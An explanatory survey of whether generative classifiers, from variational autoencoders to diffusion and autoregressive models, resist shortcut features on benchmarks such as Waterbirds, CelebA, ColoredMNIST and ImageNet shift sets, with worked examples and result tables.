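# Generative classifiers on benchmarks of spurious correlation and subpopulation shift

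## Shortcuts, groups and two ways to train a classifier

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a written comment, to one of a fixed set of classes. There are two ways to train one. A discriminative classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of each class y given the input x. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of an input given its class, so it models what members of each class look like. It assigns a new input to the class that makes that input most probable, after allowing for how common each class is. Discriminative training has dominated since neural networks took over image recognition in 2012. Interest in generative classifiers has revived, partly because of the claim that they are more robust, in that they depend less on features that only happen to go with the label. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025)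 makes this claim most directly.

A spurious feature, or shortcut, accompanies the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. A core feature defines the label and stays predictive when the data change. In a photograph of a duck on a pond, the duck is the core feature and the pond is the shortcut. A classifier that relies on the pond scores well on photographs like this one but fails when the duck is in a wood.

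### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned this example into a dataset called Waterbirds. They started from the Caltech-UCSD Birds photographs, which come with a species name and a pixel-level outline of each bird. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and mallards, as "waterbirds" and every other species as "landbirds". They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scenery photograph from the Places dataset, showing either water (ocean or natural lakes) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds were placed on water and 95% of landbirds on land, and the remaining 5% of each class were placed on the opposite background.

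A group is the set of all examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature. Waterbirds has four groups, one for each combination of label and background. In the minority groups, the shortcut predicts the wrong label. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the size of each group in Waterbirds and in CelebA, the other image benchmark common in this literature.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
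|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 180 |

Both remain in use: *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) works with the same training counts.

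The Waterbirds test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues balanced it because a test set with the training proportions would have held only about 64 waterbirds on land, too few for a reliable estimate. They balanced the validation set the same way, so tuning a model on it uses information about the shift that the training set does not provide.

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. The task is to predict whether the person is blond, and gender is the shortcut, because blond men are rare. The correlation is more lopsided than in Waterbirds. Only 2% of the men in the training set are blond, but 76% of the women are not blond either, so a classifier that used gender alone would be most accurate if it always answered "not blond". Gender can mislead a classifier only in combination with other evidence, when that evidence leaves the answer in doubt.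 The test set has only 180 blond men, so one photograph changes the accuracy on this group by more than half a percentage point, and at an accuracy of 50% the standard error is 3.7 points. A gap of three or four points between two methods on this group may be noise.

### Measuring the damage

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Suppose a Waterbirds classifier correctly labels 99% of landbirds on land, 80% of landbirds on water, 60% of waterbirds on land and 97% of waterbirds on water. Its worst-group accuracy is 60%, but its average accuracy, weighted by the training proportions, is 97.4%. The errors on waterbirds on land barely lower the average because that group makes up 1.2% of the training data.

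These invented figures are close to real ones. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, by empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training on the average loss and the usual discriminative baseline. It reached an average test accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% on Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA. The same networks classified at least 99.9% of every group correctly in training, so they had fitted the rare examples without learning from them what distinguishes the classes. The baseline also depends on how the network is trained. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped the Waterbirds network after one pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8% but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. These networks also started from weights learned from other images, so a comparison in which all models train from scratch, with random initial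 weights and only the benchmark's own training set, needs its own baseline.

In-distribution accuracy is measured on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution accuracy on data drawn from a different one. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, describes the training and test data as mixtures of domains in different proportions. Under subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, and only the proportions change. Waterbirds fits this description if each group counts as a domain. Waterbirds on land go from 1.2% of the training images to 11.1% of the test images, and landbirds on land from 73% to 39%. Under domain shift, the test data come from a source absent from training. For example, a tumor classifier may be trained on slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from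 another, whose share goes from 0% of the training data to 100% of the test data. Some problems combine the two shifts, such as satellite images from later years in which some regions are also scarce.

A classifier may do better out of distribution simply because it is a better classifier. To separate that effect from robustness, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 models for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Among standard models, accuracy on the ordinary test set predicted accuracy on most of the newly collected test sets closely. They fitted a trend line β through those models and defined effective robustness as

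ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test set and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one. Take their example of one model that scores 80% and then 75%, and another that scores 90% and then 76%. If the trend predicts 68% for the first and 79% for the second (numbers chosen here for illustration), their effective robustness is +7 and −3 points, although the second is more accurate on both test sets.

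A positive value does not by itself make a method useful. If the first model came from modifying a network that had scored 77% under the shift, the modification lowered that score by two points when it was meant to raise it. Taori and colleagues call this change relative robustness and ask for both values to be positive. The first measure also depends on the line, which 78 standard ImageNet models determine much better than a dozen training runs on a small benchmark do.

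### Two training objectives

Discriminative training usually minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −ln p(y | x) over the training examples, where y is the correct label. With two classes, the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the logit has magnitude 1 − p(y | x). This is 0.5 for an image whose correct label gets 50% probability and 0.01 for one whose correct label gets 99%, whether the network relied on the bird or the lake.

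A toy model with one weight for the bird and one for the background shows the effect on Waterbirds. At the start, each of the 4,795 images pushes the bird weight in the right direction with strength 0.5, for a total of about 2,400. If the background weight grows first, it settles where the model gives 95% probability to the label that the background suggests. At that point, the 4,555 majority images push it up with strength 0.05 each and the 240 minority images push it down with strength 0.95 each, so the two totals of about 228 cancel. The total push on the bird weight has by then fallen to about 456, a fifth of its initial value. Half of that comes from the 240 minority images, which a large network can also fit by memorization.

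In this toy model, learning of the core feature slows but does not stop. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) show a more severe case in *Gradient Starvation*. They trained a small network on points in a plane where both coordinates helped to separate two classes. When they shifted the points slightly so that the horizontal coordinate alone could separate the classes by a narrow margin, the network ignored the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimizer did not make the network use it. Li and colleagues explain shortcut learning in the same way: the network fits the majority examples through the shortcut, the gradient from those examples shrinks, and the network overfits the remaining minority examples.

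Generative training minimizes −ln p(x | y) instead. The loss now covers the whole input, so a model that has learned to expect lakes behind waterbirds still incurs loss on every badly predicted feather. Li and colleagues therefore expected the training signal to persist, and later measured gradients to check. To classify, the trained model needs Bayes' rule,

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x),

where p(y) is the share of each class and p(x) is the same for all classes, so that the decision goes to the class with the largest p(x | y) p(y). The expectation concerns what the model learns, however. How much weight the background then carries in the decision is a separate matter, and a generative classifier has certainly learned the background too. Li and colleagues' answer is that the model should weight each feature by how consistently it goes with the label.

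The older view favored training a classifier to predict the label directly. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) quotes the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice to "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". Modeling every pixel of a photograph is a much more general problem than naming the bird in it.

### Why exact models agree

Bayes' rule gives the exact p(y | x) from the exact p(x | y) and p(y) of the training distribution. A perfect generative classifier would therefore match a perfect discriminative one on every possible input, and neither would be more resistant to shortcuts than the other.

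In Waterbirds the background deserves a definite weight. Water appears behind 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds, a ratio of 19 to 1. The log-odds of "waterbird", the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "landbird", is a sum when bird and background are independent within each class, as they roughly are when the backgrounds are pasted in:

log-odds = ln [p(waterbird) / p(landbird)] + evidence from the bird + evidence from the background.

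A water background should add ln 19, about 2.9, to the log-odds of "waterbird", and a land background should subtract the same amount. This is the best way for either kind of classifier to use the background on data like the training data. In CelebA the changes are smaller and unequal. A male face lowers the log-odds of "blond" by 2.1, and a female face raises it by 0.6.

Such amounts matter only when the core feature leaves some doubt. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that in Waterbirds the bird's body determines the label. Where the bird is plainly visible, its evidence far outweighs the background's 2.9, so an exact model of either kind effectively ignores the background. Trained networks still rely on it. Puli and colleagues gave a linear model 1,000 examples with 300 features, including a core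 feature that was always right and a shortcut that was right 90% of the time but ten times as large. Trained with cross-entropy, the model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy stayed below 40% on test data where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time. They attribute this to gradient descent, which on separable data approaches the solution with the widest margin relative to the size of its weights. A large shortcut, with random noise to cover the exceptions, gives a wider margin than the core feature does. The fault lies in the training procedure, since the model could have represented the correct p(y | x).

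If generative and discriminative classifiers behave differently, the difference must come from training of this kind, finite data, wrong assumptions in the model or the decision threshold. Ng and Jordan studied the effect of finite data on naive Bayes, a generative classifier that treats features as independent within each class, and logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart. With unlimited data, logistic regression has equal or lower error. But under suitable conditions, naive Bayes comes close to its own limit with a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of the number of features, while logistic regression may need a number proportional to the number of features. In *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) derive the same two rates with logistic regression trained on log-loss, as it is in practice. These results concern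 average error in linear models, so they make a generative advantage plausible on a training set with 56 waterbirds on land but do not establish one.

Wrong assumptions can have the opposite effect. Suppose a generative model treats the left and right halves of the scenery as independent within each class, when both halves always show the same kind of scene. The model then counts the background twice, adding 5.9 to the log-odds instead of 2.9, and treats a lake as 361-to-1 evidence. Logistic regression can compensate by giving each half a smaller weight, as it can with redundant features in general, according to lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

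Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1 in the Waterbirds training set, so an exact classifier calls a bird in a forest a waterbird only if the evidence from the bird itself favors waterbird by more than about 62 to 1. If the classifier assumes equal class shares instead, this threshold falls to 19 to 1, and the classifier does better on waterbirds on land. It does worse on landbirds on water, because the threshold for them rises from about 6 to 1 to 19 to 1. Li and colleagues include the class shares p(y) in their general algorithm but describe their image classifier as choosing the class with the highest p(x | y), which amounts to assuming equal shares. Two exact models that differed only in this assumption would have different worst-group accuracies.

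## Up to 2022: variational autoencoder classifiers learn the shortcut

Researchers hoped that modeling the input would protect a classifier from shortcuts before any benchmark result supported the idea. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, observed that discriminative training lets a network rely on any feature that separates the classes and doesn't teach it what a realistic example looks like. For example, standard networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant, because texture alone is usually enough to separate the classes. Learning to generate the data, by contrast, forces a network to model every variation in it. Geirhos and colleagues cautioned that this need not produce useful representations, let alone good accuracy out of distribution. Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Chroma-VAE*, report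 that others were more optimistic and hoped a generative component would by itself make a model learn more than the shortcut. When they tested this with variational autoencoders, the generative component alone was not enough.

### Two ways to classify with a variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder (VAE), the model that *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) introduced, consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image x into a short list of numbers z, the latent code, or more exactly into a mean and a variance for each number. The decoder turns a code back into an image. Computing p(x) exactly would require an integral over all possible codes, so training maximizes a lower bound on its logarithm, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

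log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

Here q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution over codes, and p(z) is a fixed prior, typically a standard Gaussian. The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the image well. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from the prior. Penalizing this divergence limits how much information the codes can carry.

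One of the two ways to add labels is the class-conditional form, p(y) p(x | y), which is a generative classifier as defined earlier. With a VAE, the natural procedure is to compute the image's ELBO under each class and compare the results. This introduces an error because the ELBO is lower than the true log-likelihood, as *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) explains, and the gap can differ between classes.

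The hybrid form, p(x) p(y | x), uses one VAE for all images and a small classifier network that predicts the label from the mean of the latent code. Its loss for one example is

−ELBO(x) − λ log p(y | x),

where the weight λ keeps the label term from disappearing beside the much larger image term. Yang and colleagues worked mainly with this form, because they wanted a single latent space for all classes.

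The hybrid classifies with a p(y | x) trained with cross-entropy, as in ERM, so it is not a generative classifier. The decoder can affect its decision only through the shared encoder. A failure of the hybrid is therefore weak evidence about the class-conditional form. Li and colleagues later found on text that adding p(x) to the discriminative objective did not help, whereas p(x | y) did.

### Reversed colors

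ColoredMNIST is a two-class task on handwritten digits, which *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) constructed so that the shortcut (color) predicts the label better than the core feature (the digit). Digits 0 to 4 form one class and 5 to 9 the other, but a random quarter of the labels are wrong, so even a classifier that recognizes every digit scores 75%. Each digit is either red or green. In Yang and colleagues' version, the color agrees with the label in 90% of the training images and 10% of the images in the reversed test set.

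ERM scored 87.8% in distribution and 17.8% with the colors reversed. The hybrid VAE classifier scored 89.0% and 13.2%. Yang and colleagues also trained a VAE on the images alone and fitted a separate classifier to its codes, which gave 89.7% and 11.4%. Because that encoder was trained without labels, they could not have made it favor color over shape. Its codes presumably also represented the digit, since the decoder needed it to reconstruct the image, but the classifier still relied on color.

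An exact model of the training distribution would produce numbers much like these. Color and digit are independent within each class, so the color shifts the log-odds by ln 9, about 2.2, and the digit shifts them by ln 3, about 1.1. When the two conflict, the prediction follows the color. The exact p(y | x) of the training distribution therefore scores 90% in distribution and 10% on the reversed set, and the VAE classifiers came closer to this than ERM did. Any classifier, generative or discriminative, that estimates the ColoredMNIST training distribution well will fail on the reversed set. The same is not true of Waterbirds, where the bird determines the label.

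### A blue patch on blond people

The study's one reported test of a class-conditional model used CelebA photographs. Yang and colleagues pasted a blue square of 10 by 10 pixels onto 90% of the training photographs of blond people and no others. They then measured accuracy with the square on every blond person, with no squares, and with the square on everyone who is not blond.

| Model | Patch on blond people | No patches | Patch on the wrong class |
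|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 99.83 | 90.90 | 4.45 |
| Hybrid VAE | 99.65 | 89.47 | 4.69 |
| VAE without labels, then a classifier | 99.64 | 91.49 | 9.86 |
| Class-conditional model | 93.52 | 61.19 | 3.95 |

Yang and colleagues take the last column to show that class-conditional models do as badly as the rest, but that column has the same flaw as reversed ColoredMNIST. A patch on a person who is not blond never occurs in training, so a classifier with an exact p(x | y) gives such an image zero probability under "not blond" and labels the person blond. If the test set has the usual CelebA proportions, 86.7% of the people in it are not blond, and a perfect model of the training data would score at most 13.3%.

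The middle column is more informative. A missing patch should lower the log-odds of "blond" by only ln 10, about 2.3. Clearly visible hair ought to outweigh that, so an exact model would lose little accuracy here. The class-conditional model scored 61.19%, far below ERM and, on the same assumption about proportions, about 25 points below the score for always answering "not blond". It also scored below the other models when the patch was there to help. So it classified hair poorly and also relied on the patch, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two faults.

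Poor classification was a known weakness of such models. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) trained class-conditional flow models, which compute likelihoods exactly. Accuracy was 96.9% on MNIST's handwritten digits but only 56.8% on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. They attribute the poor classification to the likelihood objective. Knowing which of ten classes an image belongs to saves at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, when encoding it, while the whole image takes roughly 10,000 bits at the 3.47 bits per dimension that their CIFAR-10 model achieved. A model can therefore make almost no use of the label and still have an excellent likelihood. Adding an explicit classification loss raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 83.2% and made the likelihood slightly worse.

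This qualifies the argument that generative training keeps supplying a signal after the model learns the shortcut. The signal does persist, but it is mostly about pose, lighting and scenery, with very little about what distinguishes the classes.

### Shortcuts as cheap codes

Yang and colleagues explain the preference for shortcuts in terms of compression. A network that must fit labels with a limited representation should keep the features that predict the label with the least information. Recording whether a blue patch is present takes one bit, while hair takes more because the network has to locate it, tell it apart from the background and judge it under varying light.

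They tested this on the patched photographs by training an ordinary discriminative classifier, freezing it, and then training a decoder to reconstruct the images from its hidden layer. The decoder reproduced the patch sharply but the faces less faithfully. The faces of people with a patch came out as roughly the same standard face, so the hidden layer had kept little information about them beyond the patch. They also varied the width of the hidden layer between 4, 32 and 128 units and used heatmaps to see which parts of the picture affected the prediction most. The narrower the layer, the more the heatmap concentrated on the patch.

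This explanation is plausible for discriminative training and for the hybrid, whose classifier has the same incentive. It applies less easily to p(x | y), where no classifier selects features and the comparison between classes adds up evidence from every pixel.

### Chroma-VAE

The remedy, Chroma-VAE, uses the preference for simple codes to remove those codes. The name refers to chromatography, which separates the components of a mixture.

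1. Split the latent code into two parts, z₁ and z₂. For ColoredMNIST the code had 32 numbers, a quarter of them in z₁. For CelebA it had 128, half of them in z₁.
2. Train the encoder, the decoder and a first classifier together. The decoder reconstructs the image from both parts, but the classifier sees only z₁, so the label loss shapes z₁ alone. The shortcut should end up there, while z₂ holds most of what else the decoder needs.
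3. Freeze the encoder and discard the first classifier.
4. Train a new classifier on z₂ and use it for prediction.

To check the split, Yang and colleagues kept one part of a code, replaced the other with random noise, and decoded the result. Keeping z₁ from a patched photograph produced many different faces, all with the patch, while keeping z₂ produced faces close to the original, some with the patch and some without.

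The new classifier scored 72.5% on ordinary ColoredMNIST and 72.4% on the reversed version, close to the ceiling of 75%. A classifier trained on black-and-white digits, meant as the shortcut-free reference, scored only 60.8% and 65.6%. That reference looks weak, since the equivalent model in *Invariant Risk Minimization* reached about 73% on both. Wrong labels are a likely reason. A classifier that memorized them and copied the label of the most similar training image would be right 62.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues' best classifier on z₂ was a k-nearest-neighbor rule, which averages out the label noise by taking a vote among many similar images.

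When the blue patch was on the wrong class, Chroma-VAE scored 87.24% and ERM scored 4.45%. Chroma-VAE could beat an exact model of the training data because it had discarded the patch, so better density estimation would not have produced this score.

Yang and colleagues then moved to harder tasks. For CelebA, they removed all examples of the minority groups from training, so that every blond person was a woman and everyone else was a man. They did the same for a second CelebA task, predicting whether annotators had marked a face as attractive, with smiling as the shortcut. The chest X-ray task was to detect pneumonia in scans from two sources. Scans from one source were 90% negative and scans from the other were 90% positive, so traces of the scanner could be used to predict the diagnosis. The competing method, Just Train Twice (JTT), trains a model briefly, gives more weight to the examples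 that model gets wrong, and trains again.

| Task | ERM: average / worst group | JTT: average / worst group | Chroma-VAE: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond (shortcut: gender) | 64.2 / 29.4 | 65.3 / 28.3 | 82.0 / 54.4 |
| CelebA, attractive (shortcut: smiling) | 62.5 / 21.5 | 64.7 / 30.0 | 66.9 / 53.1 |
| Chest X-rays (shortcut: source) | 85.0 / 10.3 | 64.2 / 52.3 | 59.9 / 57.8 |

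Average accuracy rose on both CelebA tasks. On the X-rays it fell by 25 points, to not far above chance, and much of the gain in worst-group accuracy there came from the classifier being mediocre on every group. Yang and colleagues suspect that the VAE modeled X-rays too poorly for z₂ to retain the signs of pneumonia.

The CelebA setting suits Chroma-VAE unusually well. Without minority groups, it is impossible to tell from the training data whether the label means hair or gender, and JTT has no informative mistakes to learn from. Chroma-VAE assumes that the simpler feature is the wrong one. If the core feature were simpler, the same procedure would discard it.

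z₂ may also retain some of the shortcut. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), who propose a rival method in *Shortcut Invariance*, found that most of Chroma-VAE's robustness disappeared when they replaced the nearest-neighbor rule with logistic regression or a small neural network. They attribute this to the shortcut remaining in z₂ on a reduced scale. A feature that varies little has little effect on the distances that nearest-neighbor rules use, but a trained classifier can give it a larger weight.

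### Large shortcuts and weak image models

A colored digit and a blue patch are among the most compact shortcuts. Yang and colleagues expected Chroma-VAE to have trouble with Waterbirds, where the backgrounds fill most of the picture and take far more information to describe. Pal and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds, again without minority groups in training, and its worst-group accuracy was 11.2%, compared with 23.9% for ERM. This confirms the limit that Yang and colleagues expected, but it doesn't show how a class-conditional model would treat such a background. The explanation based on how compactly a shortcut can be encoded gives no clear prediction for that case.

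The quality of the generative models is the other open question. A VAE with a Gaussian decoder scores an image by squared pixel error. In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) suggest that such distances are meaningful for MNIST digits but match human perception poorly on natural images. Their class-conditional classifier used a score-based model, closely related to the diffusion models discussed next, and reached 95.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 95.42% for a comparable discriminative network. Generative classifiers therefore need not have low accuracy. The evidence for robustness was weaker. On corrupted versions of the same images, their classifier averaged 76.2% against 74.4%, but this included noise corruptions, which resemble a score-based model's training data. Without them, it averaged 75.7% against 80.2%.

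## 2023: diffusion models become classifiers

By 2023, diffusion models were the leading image generators, and they could also classify images without any change to the trained network. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) called their procedure for this Diffusion Classifier in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*. Two of them, Alexander Li and Deepak Pathak, later wrote *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. Clark and Jaini (2023) described a similar method in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*. Much of this early work used text-to-image models. One such model had a 99% bias toward shape over texture in tests reported in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2024). However, text-to-image models are trained on extra images, so they can't be compared on equal data with classifiers trained only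 on a benchmark. A class-conditional model trained only on the benchmark's own images avoids this problem.

### From noise prediction to likelihood

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Adding noise to an image x at level t, which runs from 1 to 1,000, gives

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise, one random number for each number in the image, and ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 at the lowest level to almost 0 at the highest. The image looks untouched at level 1 and is practically pure noise at level 1,000. A neural network ε_θ takes x_t, the level t and the class y as inputs and predicts ε. Each training step picks an image, a level and some noise at random, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y)‖². Generating an image means starting from pure noise and removing a little of the predicted noise at a time.

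The class label helps when the noisy image is ambiguous. A large pale dog under heavy noise could be a Samoyed or a Great Pyrenees, and the network fills in a different coat and muzzle for each breed. The correct breed should usually give the better prediction.

The prediction error bounds the likelihood in much the same way as in a variational autoencoder. The noising steps take the place of the encoder, though they are fixed and involve no learning, and the denoising steps take the place of the decoder. The evidence lower bound then contains one Kullback–Leibler divergence per noise level, between the ideal Gaussian for that denoising step and the network's Gaussian. For two Gaussians of equal variance, this divergence is proportional to the squared distance between their means, which in turn is proportional to the squared error in the predicted noise. Apart from a small term for the final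 denoising step, which Diffusion Classifier drops, the result is

log p(x | y) ≥ C − Σ_t w_t · E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y)‖².

The weights w_t follow from the noise schedule, and C is the same for every class. A lower error under a class therefore means a higher bound on the image's log-likelihood under that class. Most large diffusion models first compress the image, for example from 512 × 512 color pixels to 64 × 64 × 4 numbers, so the bound applies to the compressed version.

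### The Diffusion Classifier algorithm

To classify an image x, Diffusion Classifier goes through these steps:

1. Choose N noise levels t₁, …, t_N, evenly spaced between 1 and 1,000, and draw one noise sample εᵢ for each.
2. Add each noise sample to the image at its level.
3. For every class y, predict the noise in each of these noisy images and record the squared error.
4. Average the errors for each class and choose the class with the lowest average:

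ŷ = argmin_y (1/N) Σᵢ ‖εᵢ − ε_θ(x_{tᵢ}, tᵢ, y)‖².

The classifier chooses the class with the lowest error because the error enters the bound with a minus sign. Li and colleagues omit the minus sign from the approximation in their later shortcut study but still choose the class with the lowest error. Both versions assume that all classes are equally common.

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues chose evenly spaced noise levels based on experiments. When they compared strategies, levels spread over the whole range gave the best results as the number of samples grew, even though the best single level for classifying photographs of 37 pet breeds was near the middle, at about t = 500. They suspect that repeating a few levels biases the estimate of the bound.

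Step 3 takes a lot of computation, which the algorithm can reduce by dropping unlikely classes early. For the pet breeds, it tries every class 25 times, keeps the five with the lowest average error, and tries each of those another 225 times. This takes about 2,000 network evaluations instead of 9,250. Clark and Jaini instead run at least 20 trials per class, then use a paired t-test to discard any class whose errors are significantly higher than the current leader's.

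Using the same noise for every class matters more than it may seem. As an example, the table below gives invented errors for a photograph of a Great Pyrenees with four noise samples.

| Noise sample | Error as Great Pyrenees | Error as Samoyed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 212.0 | 212.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 148.3 | 149.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 305.6 | 306.9 | 1.3 |
| D | 176.1 | 177.2 | 1.1 |
| Average | 210.5 | 211.5 | 1.0 |

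The error depends far more on the noise than on the breed. If Great Pyrenees had received only samples A and C, and Samoyed only B and D, the averages would have been 258.8 and 163.1, and the classifier would have chosen Samoyed. When both breeds receive the same noise, its effect cancels in the last column, where the average difference is 1.0 with a standard error of 0.13. With separate noise for each breed, the standard error from four samples would be about 49, and reducing it to 0.5 would take about 38,000 samples per breed.

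Real errors behave in a similar way. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues report that even thousands of independent samples could not separate classes reliably, but the difference in error between two breeds stayed fairly constant from one noise sample to the next. In Clark and Jaini's tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, shared noise cut the number of samples by a factor of roughly 100, and pruning by a further factor of 8 to 10.

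### Equal weights beat the likelihood bound

The formula in step 4 omits the weights w_t, so every timestep counts equally. Diffusion models usually train this way because it improves the generated images, and Diffusion Classifier does the same. The choice has a large effect on accuracy. With the same network and 256 × 256 images, equal weighting scored 77.5% on ImageNet and the true variational bound scored 71.6%. At 512 × 512, the scores were 79.1% and 74.0%.

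Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, found the same pattern, with 75.1% for equal weights and 66.3% for the bound. Weights that emphasized the noisiest images scored 12.6%. Clark and Jaini also did not use the training weights. They fitted weights to labeled CIFAR-100 images, approximated them with a simple decaying function, and used that function on all their datasets.

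Equal weighting probably classifies better than the variational bound because it gives more weight to higher noise levels, where knowing the class helps more. The variational bound gives the most weight to low noise levels, where the network only has to restore fine detail and can do so from the surrounding pixels whatever the class. This is likely the same problem that Fetaya and colleagues identified in flow models, where the label accounts for a tiny part of the likelihood.

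The better-performing score therefore no longer estimates log p(x | y). This weakens the argument that exact generative and discriminative models would agree. Even a perfect diffusion model, scored with equal weights, could give the background in Waterbirds more or less influence than the exact p(y | x) does. Which of these happens presumably depends on whether the shortcut lies in fine texture, which equal weighting plays down, or in large shapes and colors.

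### The first comparison on equal data

To compare generative and discriminative classifiers trained on the same data, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues used the Diffusion Transformer (DiT), a class-conditional model trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. They compared it with ResNets and vision transformers (ViTs) trained on those images with cross-entropy. DiT's training altered the images only by flipping them horizontally, whereas discriminative training typically distorts them more strongly to prevent overfitting.

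They tested on ImageNet and three shifted datasets. ImageNetV2 is a newly collected test set. ImageNet-A covers 200 classes and contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. ObjectNet shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, and they used the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Classifier, 512 × 512 | 79.1 | 30.2 | 33.9 | 66.7 |
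| Diffusion Classifier, 256 × 256 | 77.5 | 20.0 | 32.1 | 64.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.2 | 20.8 | 39.9 | 69.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 80.4 | 16.7 | 36.8 | 67.5 |
| ViT-L/32 | 77.9 | 11.9 | 32.1 | 64.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.7 | 4.7 | 39.1 | 65.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 36.4 | 63.2 |

The ImageNet results showed that a model of p(x | y) could now classify a thousand kinds of object about as well as good discriminative networks. On ImageNet-A, the higher-resolution version of Diffusion Classifier scored 30.2%, against 20.8% for the best baseline, although that baseline was more accurate on ImageNet itself. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues put Diffusion Classifier's effective robustness at 15 to 25 points, measured against the trend of hundreds of discriminative models. They knew of no earlier method that had achieved substantial effective robustness without extra training data.

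The diffusion classifier showed no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Its higher-resolution version scored below both ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on ObjectNet, even though it was more accurate than either on ImageNet.

As Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues point out, ImageNet-A is also an unusual test because it contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. ResNet-50 therefore scores 0.0%, and networks that make similar mistakes also do badly. A classifier that misclassifies different photographs has an advantage even if it is no more robust in general. The baselines suggest that this effect is real. ViT-L/32 and ResNet-101 have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, but on ImageNet-A ViT-L/32, whose architecture differs more from ResNet-50's, scores 11.9% while ResNet-101 scores 4.7%.

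The result also depends on how the algorithm measures error. When Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues replaced squared errors with absolute errors at the higher resolution, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 75.6% on ImageNet and from 30.2% to 13.2% on ImageNet-A. The trained network was the same in both cases, so the generative training objective alone cannot explain the 30.2% accuracy on ImageNet-A.

### Later ImageNet tests

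Two later studies compared diffusion models with autoregressive image models, which turn an image into a sequence of tokens and predict each token from the earlier ones. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the likelihood of the sequence directly, without the bound or repeated noise sampling that diffusion models need.

Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, classified images with a visual autoregressive (VAR) model, which predicts an image from coarse to fine. Their best version, A-VARC⁺, added fine-tuning that lowers an image's likelihood under wrong labels. It scored 89.3% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, close to the diffusion classifier's 90.3%. On the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, it scored 34.0%, against 53.7% for the diffusion classifier and 43.8% to 55.2% for the discriminative networks. Chen and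 colleagues conclude that the robustness reported for diffusion classifiers probably comes from training on noisy images rather than from the generative objective itself.

The gap between the two generative classifiers is large enough that it is probably real. The diffusion classifier's lead over most of the discriminative networks is less certain, because the shifted test sets had only about 1,000 images each, giving a standard error of about 1.6 points. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, the diffusion classifier scored 38.3%, below every ResNet and ViT in the comparison.

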